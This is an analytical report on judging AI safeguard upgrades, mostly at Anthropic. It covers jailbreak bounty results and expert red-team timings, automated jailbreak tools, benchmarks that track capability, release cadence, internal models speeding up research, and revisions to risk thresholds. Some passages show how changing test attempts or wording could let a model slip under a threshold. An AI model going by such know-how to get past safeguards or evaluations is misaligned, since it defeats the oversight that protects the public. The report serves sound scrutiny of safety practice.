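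The vulnerability rates are based on very few discoveries. Testers found 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older filter and one in 198,000 on the production filter. If the two were equally robust, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. The evidence of improvement is stronger when the three newer filters are combined. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on those filters, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 5% of the time.

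The test conditions also changed. The older filter protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange and two-stage filters protected Claude Opus 4, and the production filter protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues think the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 matters little, because resistance to attack depends mainly on the classifier. Before testing the two-stage filter, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. The larger reward and extra help favored the attackers, so the figures may understate how good the newer filters are, but the new questions could have made attacks either easier or harder. Experts working outside the reward program did find jailbreaks that beat the two-stage filter across the questions, using automated tools and substantial effort.

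Counting successful attacks also leaves out how useful the answers are. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but it got 49% right under one jailbreak and 32% under another. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore get much worse answers, and a filter that forces attackers to use methods that degrade the answers more lowers risk even if the same share of attacks succeeds.

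### What outside testers have found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For biological misuse, the experts took 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public, and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to jailbreak the later one. This is good evidence that the best defenses improved, but comparing two different systems doesn't isolate the effect of any one upgrade.

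Progress has also been uneven. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and basic methods worked on some recent systems. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's attack team, said jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A better biology filter is therefore little evidence of better protection against hacking. However, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

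Hours of effort are an unreliable measure of how strong a safeguard is, because attackers' tools improve. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its own automated attacker had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 of its comparisons, which covered eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons filters. The automated attacker took 24 to 48 hours, while the human competitions had run for weeks or months. A filter that took skilled people 50 hours to break in 2025 could therefore take much less time to break a year later, even if the filter hadn't changed. Testers can correct for this by attacking the old filter again with the new tools.

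Money is another way to measure an attacker's effort. The research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) and $278 for the other weak model, Gemini 3.1 Pro (*AI Security Leaderboard*, technical report, 2026). FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

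FAR.AI points out that developers usually compare a model only with its own predecessor, which cannot show whether either is well protected. FAR.AI's own ranking compares products at one date, so it cannot isolate the effect of an upgrade. Repeated tests could, but FAR.AI plans to revise its methods as attacks change, so it would have to retest older models each time. The spread in prices also affects the industry's total risk, because an attacker refused by one model can try another. A better filter on the best-protected product may then prevent little harm.

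### Safety scores that rise with capability

Many safety scores come from benchmarks (standard sets of questions) rather than attacks, and some rise simply because models become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) introduced a test for this in *Safetywashing*. They gave a set of language models a dozen ordinary capability benchmarks, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and extracted the single scale that best explained the differences between the models. For chat models, it explained about 71% of the variation. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking on that scale.

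| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

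Higher scores mean safer behavior in every row. Capability benchmarks correlate with one another at about 68% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability at 80% is close to being another capability benchmark. A company could raise its score on such a benchmark by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to behave worse, so an improvement on that benchmark is more impressive.

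An outsider can allow for this by checking how other models of similar capability score. If a new model gains 10 points on a truthfulness benchmark, and models that became equally capable without the new safety technique gained 9, the outsider can attribute about one point to the technique.

Testing on a fixed model avoids most of the problem. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches what turns out to be true. Across language models, its correlation with accuracy is about 96%, so using it to compare models is misleading. But it may be a good way to compare two techniques for improving that match on a single model.

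The UK AI Security Institute later applied the same test to attack resistance. It compared models' scores on a hard science benchmark with their resistance in a public attack competition, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. This fits the finding in *Safetywashing* that how closely safety scores track capability depends on the benchmark. Davies attributes the gains in resistance to engineering investment, so a rise in attack resistance is better evidence of a safeguard upgrade than a rise in most of the scores above.

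Other benchmarks mislead in the opposite direction. Scale AI, a company that sells AI data and testing, notes that two common benchmarks, WMDP and VCT, measure what a model knows about dangerous subjects, not how strong its safeguards are. A more capable model can therefore look more dangerous on these benchmarks even if its filter has improved. Scale AI adds that safety tests rarely weigh resistance to misuse against wrongly refused requests.

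A result from one model may not carry over to the next. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, also from FAR.AI, compares models with and without their safeguards and finds that the gap in harmful behavior often widens as models grow, so a larger model's safeguards often have more harmful behavior to prevent.

### What to record

A filter protects only the traffic it screens. If it stops 95% of attacks in testing but 10% of real attacks go through a channel where it doesn't run, it stops 85.5% of the total, and nearly three times as many succeed as expected from the test. Attackers who know about the open channel will use it more. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that its filters at first covered only biological weapons and that some vetted customers were exempt. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*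 reports that the filters did not run on the company's human-feedback traffic for eleven months. Anthropic's report describes the cost only as "moderate compute overhead", which is too vague to compare protection with savings.

An observer should therefore record six things about each upgrade. For Anthropic's production filter, the entries would be as follows.

| What to record | Entry for the production filter |
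|---|---|
| Date | Trial on live traffic, December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 |
| Scope | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Measured effect | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the older filter |
| Cost | 3.5% of the older filter's computing; 0.05% of ordinary requests refused |
| Who measured it | Anthropic, using outside attackers whom it paid for successes |
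| Traffic covered | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the trial; check other models, exempt customers and contractors |

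## Reading release dates after a safeguard upgrade

If a company uses a better safeguard to scale faster, its later models should come out sooner or be more capable at release. Anthropic's safeguard upgrade is a convenient test. On May 22, 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 safeguards, after releasing every earlier model under a weaker standard.

### Anthropic's releases, March 2024 to November 2026

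The series counts each date on which Anthropic opened a new model to all customers, and counts models launched together once. It leaves out the Haiku models, which are the smallest and cheapest, and models that only selected customers can use. The first date comes from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Claude*, and the rest come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* and its *Release notes* for the Claude apps. The last column is a measure of general capability.

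| Date | Model | Days since previous | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 4, 2024 | Claude 3 | | 126.5 |
| Jun 20, 2024 | Sonnet 3.5 | 108 | 130.0 |
| Oct 22, 2024 | Sonnet 3.5, upgraded | 124 | 134.3 |
| Feb 24, 2025 | Sonnet 3.7 | 125 | 141.8 |
| May 22, 2025 | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 87 | 143.0 |
| Aug 5, 2025 | Opus 4.1 | 75 | 144.4 |
| Sep 29, 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | 55 | 146.9 |
| Nov 24, 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 56 | 150.0 |
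| Feb 5, 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 73 | 155.0 |
| Feb 17, 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 152.2 |
| Apr 16, 2026 | Opus 4.7 | 58 | 155.9 |
| May 28, 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 42 | 157.7 |
| Jun 9, 2026 | Fable 5 | 12 | 162.5 |
| Jun 30, 2026 | Sonnet 5 | 21 | 155.9 |
| Jul 24, 2026 | Opus 5 | 24 | 161.6 |
| Sep 1, 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 39 | |
| Sep 22, 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 21 | |
| Sep 28, 2026 | Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | |
| Nov 9, 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 42 | 174 |

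The median gap was 116 days before the upgrade and 40.5 days after it. There are only four early gaps, but each is longer than any of the fourteen later ones.

The upgrade explains the timing less well. If Opus 4 had been held back until its safeguards were ready, the gap before it should have been unusually long, but it was 87 days, the shortest of the four. The median gap was 56 days across the first seven gaps after the upgrade and 21 days across the last seven, so much of the speedup came about a year later and probably had other causes.

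### OpenAI and Google over the same period

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes release dates and capability scores for all the large developers. Its data end on August 13, 2026, so the comparison stops there. The table below leaves out models that anyone can download, and counts a gap that spans May 22, 2025 as a later one. A "company record" is a model that scored higher than any earlier model from the same company.

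| Company | Median days between company records, before and after | Median days between all releases, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 116 → 56 | 105 → 40 |
| OpenAI | 85 → 56 | 35.5 → 37 |
| Google | 73.5 → 129.5 | 19 → 41.5 |

Anthropic sped up more than either rival on both counts, so an industry-wide trend can't fully explain the change. But Anthropic also started slowest, and by mid-2026 it was setting company records exactly as often as OpenAI. A company that gained chips, staff and revenue could catch up like this without help from its safeguards.

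OpenAI's result depends on the counting rule. Its record-setting releases came about a third faster after May 2025, but its releases as a whole came no faster. An observer who chose the rule after seeing the dates could support either conclusion.

### Updates, names and product lines

Counting releases is a poor measure because it treats them all equally, even though they differ so much in size. Anthropic's notes describe Opus 4.1 as an incremental update, and it scored 1.4 points above Opus 4. Fable 5 came out 12 days after Opus 4.8 and scored 4.7 points higher.

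Model names don't help much. Sonnet 3.5 gained 4.3 points in its October 2024 upgrade but kept its name, so a count of new version numbers would have missed that upgrade but included Opus 4.1.

Anthropic also now sells more kinds of model. New Sonnet models came out slightly less often after the upgrade, with a median gap of 131.5 days instead of 116. The overall pace rose because Anthropic revived the Opus line and added the Fable line above it. Anthropic released no new Opus in the 444 days before May 2025, then released one about every 70 days. Having more product lines produces more launches even if the best model improves no faster.

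### Capability gained per month

The scores above come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The scale sets Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 130 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150. Since September 2024, the best score from any company has risen by about 14 points a year, or 1.2 a month. Dividing each company's gain by the time it took avoids having to decide what counts as a release.

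| Company | Best score, Mar 4, 2024 | May 22, 2025 | Aug 13, 2026 | Points per month before | Points per month after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 126.5 | 143.0 | 162.5 | 1.13 | 1.32 |
| OpenAI | 126.2 | 147.1 | 161.7 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| Google | 116.9 | 144.6 | 157.1 | 1.90 | 0.85 |

The time between Anthropic's record-setting models had halved, but its capability rose only 17% faster than before. Most of the extra launches were smaller improvements along a similar trend. Its rivals slowed over the same months, though Google's early rate is high partly because its best model in March 2024 had a low score.

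Extending the series to November brings Anthropic's rate since the upgrade to 1.76 points a month, 56% above the earlier rate. Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026, against 169 for the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The long-run trend would have put the best model at about 168 by then, so Fable 5.2 was roughly five months ahead of the trend and at the very top of the likely range under Epoch's method. This change, like the one in release dates, came long after May 2025.

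Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes an earlier acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Sonnet 3.7, gained 7.5 points in February 2025. That gain raises the "before" rate, so comparing later progress with that rate may understate how much Anthropic sped up.

Small differences in the index mean little. Opus 4.7 scored one point above Opus 4.6, but the uncertainty range around each score is more than three points wide. The index also measures general ability, not danger. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered to selected customers in April 2026, was the first model that could automatically find large numbers of severe software vulnerabilities, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A gain of a few points that includes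 such an ability can matter more for risk than a ten-point gain from better office work.

### Time for testing and breadth of access

Two models with the same score and release date can pose very different risks if one went through months of testing and the other a week. Companies rarely publish when testing began, but the dates of a staged release are visible. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, by invitation only, for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5, the first model of similar strength for the general public, followed 63 days later, which gave defenders time to look for weaknesses with a tool that most attackers didn't have. Since then Anthropic has launched each new Fable model on the same day as its restricted counterpart, so defenders no longer get a head start on each new version.

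More days of testing help only if the tests still work. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of how much its models were speeding up AI research, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in capability. A company could keep its testing period at six weeks and learn less with each release.

Fable 5 also shows why the record should include access. Anthropic described it as a Mythos-class model that it had "made safe for general use". Safeguards send queries on some sensitive topics to the weaker Opus 4.8, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to claudefa.st's *Every Claude Model*, a third-party guide. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the new guardrails sufficient for a public release. This is much better evidence than a shorter gap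 between launches, because Anthropic itself named the safeguards as the reason for wider access.

Access to the restricted versions widened too. Mythos Preview was available by invitation, and in September Mythos 5.1 went to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports. By November, organizations could qualify for Mythos 5.2 through standing verification programs. The price of a million input tokens (word fragments) also fell, from $25 with Mythos Preview to $8 with Fable 5.2, and lower prices usually lead to more use.

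Changing the filters can widen access without a new model. The claudefa.st guide reports that Fable 5.1's biology safeguards blocked 85% fewer harmless questions, which doesn't reduce safety if they still block the harmful ones. But its cybersecurity safeguards also began letting users search for vulnerabilities, which gives attackers help they didn't have before.

A release date also doesn't show whether a model stayed available. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for 19 days, starting three days after launch. According to the guide, the suspension was due to a US export-control order, so it isn't evidence about whether Anthropic was using its safeguards to lower risk.

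### Why training compute is a poor measure

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, can miss capability gains, though it seems a more objective measure of scaling than launches or benchmark scores. Regulators have also used it, often with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes most recent gains to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for getting capability out of the same computation.

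Suppose a company doubles the efficiency of its training every year and never increases the compute. Each year's model is then as capable as one that would have needed twice the compute a year earlier. A graph of the company's training compute would be flat, and an observer might conclude that it had stopped scaling.

Part of the gain comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report from a Chinese technology site, gives Kaplan's comparison of capability with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before that stage. Sonnet 3.5, its upgrade and Sonnet 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a cap on loss would have stopped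 GPT-4.5 first even though it was the weaker model.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concludes that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs misses some capable models, and the company has recommended 10²⁵ instead since June. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so it expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most.

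Epoch AI describes progress as a whole differently, as a story "dominated by scale" in which the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The two views are compatible if scale explains most of the long-run trend while one company's recent gains came mainly from better methods. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since finding better methods takes many experiments. How a company divides its research compute is therefore more informative than the size of any single training run. Anthropic has published one such figure for the week of July 13–20, 2026, when 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety work, as Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports. One week can't show a trend, but comparing the figure before and after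 an upgrade could.

### Models that stay inside the company

Apart from the research figures, these measures all depend on what a company releases, but a developer can also use a model internally. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed "Model 2", an unreleased model that was a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks. Staff used it heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work.

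Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release, and that Model 2 was one of them, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. If so, keeping the model internal is not evidence that safety held back a release.

Keeping a model internal prevents the public from misusing it, but the model can still misbehave inside the company or speed up work on its successors. If it makes research 50% faster, a next generation that would have taken nine months to develop is ready in six. The release record would look normal, or even cautious, until that generation came out.

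Something like this appears to have happened at Anthropic. The company invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine its internal data from mid-August to late October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that AI's contribution to the research explained much of the change. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade.

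The doubling is hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see steady progress with a single jump at Mythos, but that this reading is untenable once the internal models are included. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, and McCandlish acknowledged that this makes the work harder to check. He defended the decision by saying the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

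Kaplan's post partly closes the gap. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the post's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2. If every developer published such scores, an observer could calculate capability per month from the dates when companies finished their models rather than when they released them. Kaplan also suggests that developers wait before using a new frontier model to build its successor. Anthropic began a short trial of this in November, when it also delayed training its next model.

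### Patterns that favor each reading

The table assumes that tests have already shown the new safeguard to be better than the old one.

| Pattern after the upgrade | Favors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability per month and access stay on their earlier course, inside the company as well as outside | Banked | The company is doing what it would have done anyway, with better protection |
| A finished model stays unreleased, and researchers don't use it to build the next one | Banked | The company gives up both sales and research speed |
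| A restricted model becomes public, and the company cites the safeguard | Spent | The safeguard led to the added exposure |
| Capability per month rises faster than at rivals while testing time shrinks | Spent | The company is taking bigger steps with less checking |
| A model stays unreleased but does much of the company's research | Spent, at least partly | The added risk arrives later, with its successors |
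| Launches become more frequent but capability per month doesn't change | Neutral | The company has divided the same progress into smaller steps |
| New names, product lines or price tiers appear | Neutral, unless use grows | The labels alone don't change what people can do |
| Training compute stays flat | Neutral | Better methods can raise capability without it |

Judged this way, Anthropic's release dates are weak evidence about the effect of the ASL-3 upgrade. Launches became more frequent, but until the following summer they mostly divided a similar amount of progress into smaller steps. The evidence that Anthropic used a safety improvement to release models sooner is much stronger for Fable 5, where new safeguards allowed the public to use a class of model that the company had previously restricted. Even there, the dates can't show how much of the safety gain was offset by the wider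 release. That depends on how many dangerous requests still get through and how long Anthropic would have kept the model restricted without the new safeguards.

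## Reading changes to a company's risk thresholds and rules

A company can also release a model sooner by changing the rule that was holding it back. An observer can't tell from the release dates whether the company did this or made the model safe enough with a better safeguard. To find out, the observer has to compare each revision of the company's frontier safety framework with the text it replaced. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, and several of those revisions tightened one rule while loosening another.

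### How to code a revision

A single revision can tighten some rules and loosen others, so an observer should code each change separately. For each one, the observer should note whether it tightens or loosens the rule, which part of the rule it alters, how close a model was to triggering the old rule, and how openly the company announced the change.

Readers can tell whether a change loosened or tightened a rule by finding a model, or a decision about a model, that one wording allows and the other forbids. The company has loosened the rule if the new wording allows something the old one forbade, and tightened it if the reverse is true. A change is a clarification only if no such case exists. When the old wording had two plausible readings and the company picks one, the stricter reading is the right baseline, because otherwise a company could loosen any vague rule and call the change a clarification.

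A company can change the threshold, the required safeguards, the testing rules, or what it must do if its safeguards aren't ready. The testing rules cover how often the company checks its models, by what method, and who reviews the results. Changes to the last two parts are easy to miss because a company can keep the same threshold but test for it half as often, or replace a required pause with a published report.

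Loosening a rule has no effect on current releases if no model will approach the limit for years, but loosening it a week before a launch may have made that launch possible. An observer should note the number of days between the change and the next major release, and any evidence that a model was near the old limit.

Readers can judge how open a company was about a change by whether it announced the change by the time it took effect and gave its reasons. The company's own list of changes isn't enough. In May 2026, Anthropic's policy page offered marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for 2.0 or 3.0, which changed the most.

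The strongest sign that a company used a safety improvement to scale faster is that it upgraded a safeguard, then loosened a threshold or consequence, then released a model that its old rules would have blocked. If it loosened the rules without upgrading a safeguard, it accepted more risk.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2026

The table covers the main changes since version 1.0, which took effect on September 19, 2023. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), version 3.4 was still the latest in mid-November 2026, when the newest entry on Anthropic's policy page was the August Risk Report.

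| Version | Change | Part | Direction | Was a model near the old rule? | Announced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, Oct 15, 2024 | Full tests after six months of improvements, not three | Test | Looser | Anthropic had just missed the old deadline | Yes, with the lapse |
| 2.0 | Ability to replicate autonomously no longer triggers ASL-3 | Consequence | Looser | Unclear | Yes |
| 2.0 | New threshold for advancing AI research | Threshold | Tighter | No | Yes |
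| 2.0 | Wider exception if a rival lacks equivalent safeguards | Consequence | Looser | No | Not in the changelog |
| 2.1, Mar 31, 2025 | Research threshold split into two levels | Threshold | Depends on the safeguards for each level | Unclear | Yes |
| 2.1 | New threshold for aiding state weapons programs | Threshold | Tighter | No | Yes |
| 2.2, May 14, 2025 | ASL-3 security excludes sophisticated insiders | Safeguard | Looser | Eight days before Opus 4 | Yes |
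| 3.0, Feb 24, 2026 | Promise to pause dropped | Consequence | Looser | Possibly, on research | Yes |
| 3.0 | Lower research threshold removed | Threshold | Looser | Yes | Not in the announcement |
| 3.0 | Regular Risk Reports, covering some internal models | Test | Tighter | Not relevant | Yes |
| 3.1, Apr 2, 2026 | "Doubling" refers to progress, not productivity | Threshold | Clarified, toward the reading that is harder to meet | Five days before Mythos Preview | Yes |
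| 3.2, Apr 29, 2026 | Oversight trust may request outside review | Test | Tighter | Not relevant | Yes |
| 3.3, May 26, 2026 | Novel-weapons threshold focuses on replacing scarce experts | Threshold | Probably looser | Two weeks before Fable 5 | Yes, briefly |
| 3.4, July 8, 2026 | AI's contribution counts only if overall progress speeds up | Threshold | Looser than one plausible reading | Yes | Yes, with reasons |
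| 3.4 | Unredacted reports go to at least 200 staff, not all with regular clearance | Test | Looser | Not relevant | Yes |

Some of the loosened rules were probably poor ones. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and said the extra time had made the tests better. It doubled the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter cycle made its teams test often instead of testing well. That argument is plausible, and three days is a trivial delay, but the change gave the company far more time than that delay warranted.

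Version 1.0 would also have required ASL-3 safeguards for a model able to copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic later said it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the real threats were. It also said that this ability, at the level it first had in mind, didn't need such strong safeguards. If so, dropping the requirement gave up little safety. Anthropic added the threshold for AI research in the same revision, which makes it less likely that the company only wanted more freedom to release models.

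The weapons change in version 3.3 is harder to classify. The threshold now covers a model that lets a well-funded team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries that it leaves out other ways of making a new weapon. For example, the threshold might no longer cover a model that let a team succeed through sheer volume of trial and error. Anthropic names no model in its changelog that the old wording would have covered. At this threshold, the company plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, so it had less to gain from avoiding this threshold than from avoiding one that could force a pause.

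### The research threshold

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research in five of the eight revisions, more than any other rule. It was also the threshold its models were most clearly approaching.

In March 2025, Anthropic revised its risk thresholds to separate a model's ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher from its ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. Once a model reached the entry-level researcher threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it liked.

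Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the entry-level threshold and kept only the one for dramatic acceleration. The changelog refers readers to Anthropic's announcement for a summary of the changes, but the announcement doesn't mention the removal. Removing a lower threshold just as a model approaches it, and leaving the removal out of the summary, is what an observer should expect from a company making room for its next release.

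However, Anthropic was already doing much of what crossing the threshold would have required. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the same day as its warning. Risk Reports continue some of this work. The company dropped its obligation to show that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, which is a real loss, but there is no sign that the old rule was about to stop a release.

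The remaining threshold requires "double the rate of progress", or as much progress in one year as two years would normally bring. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of its use each normally triple in a year, so effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year. The threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects the doubled rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

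Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy made clear that doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough to meet the threshold. Twice as much work may produce less than twice the progress, for instance if experiments have to wait for chips, so a company would probably double productivity before it doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic's policy page describes the edit as a clarification that did not significantly change the substance, but its changelog lists "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

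Version 3.4 also settled whether the threshold is met when AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI systems doing research double it again, so progress continues at its old speed. Anthropic would not consider the threshold met, because it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and in this case the trend might simply continue. This rule fits that purpose, but it leaves out a situation in which a company depends heavily on AI to build its next models and may understand less and less of the work.

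The edit took effect on July 8, one week before the date to which the August Risk Report applies. Zinner writes that in the report's public version, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In Anthropic's ninefold example, that would mean growth of about 76-fold in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2.

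In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not, although METR's Ajeya Cotra (quoted by Mowshowitz) later thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed it. When the estimate is this close to the threshold, small choices about wording and measurement determine whether it counts as crossed.

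On November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or policy page. The filing didn't identify the future models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expected from them, so outsiders could not check the forecast, but they could still learn something by comparing drafts. The first version, from October 26, warned that Anthropic might notice a significant acceleration only after it had occurred. A week later, the company added that this had already happened.

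Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to several projects, such as ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, which AI searches for threats, and outside review of its Risk Reports. It did not oblige the company to stop. Anthropic did postpone its next training run that month, but Amodei presented this as voluntary, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was also considering another revision of the RSP, this time to keep humans in control of model development.

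### The same rule with a different test

A risk threshold can become easier to stay below without any change to its wording if the test changes. Suppose a company must strengthen its safeguards once a model completes half of a set of dangerous tasks, and the model has a 20% chance of completing any given task per attempt. If testers allow one attempt per task, the model will complete about 20% of the tasks and stay below the threshold. If they allow ten independent attempts and count a task as completed when any attempt succeeds, it will complete 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A company that switched from ten attempts to one could therefore release this model without strengthening its safeguards.

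In its 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic methods for bringing out a model's full ability, including taking the best of several attempts and letting the model reason step by step. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. There is no sign that it weakened the tests on purpose, but someone who read only the policy could not have known how hard the testers had tried to bring out the models' full ability.

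Surveys are also easy to get wrong. For its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic asked employees how they used its models, as part of its case that research automation posed very little risk. In May, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". METR wanted a larger sample and more detailed answer choices, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. Evidence from after the release of Opus 4.6 showed that the model could not do research in key areas, so the conclusion was probably right, although the survey was too weak to support it.

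Even more depends on the tests under the newer policy. Before 2024 Anthropic had to specify its evaluations in advance. Now the policy mostly recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, and Anthropic concedes that companies may differ widely about what counts as one. This flexibility is reasonable because fixed tests go out of date. But it means that even when the rules haven't changed, an observer should still compare the number of attempts, the tools given to the model, the people or tasks sampled, and who judged the results. If a company changes its test, running both versions on the same model shows how much of the change in score comes from the test.

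If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, Mowshowitz expects companies to modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He also expects them to treat an obviously dangerous model as though it had crossed a threshold, even if it technically stayed below. He would still prefer them to honor thresholds that turn out to be badly drawn, because deciding in advance is meant to protect the decision from the pressure of a pending release.

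### The end of the promise to pause

The most disputed change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) came in version 3.0, which dropped the company's commitment to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that some of the strongest safeguards, such as security that could stop a state from stealing model weights, are now recommendations for the whole industry.

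Anthropic still promises to delay models that cross the research threshold in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, when the pressure to release would be strongest.

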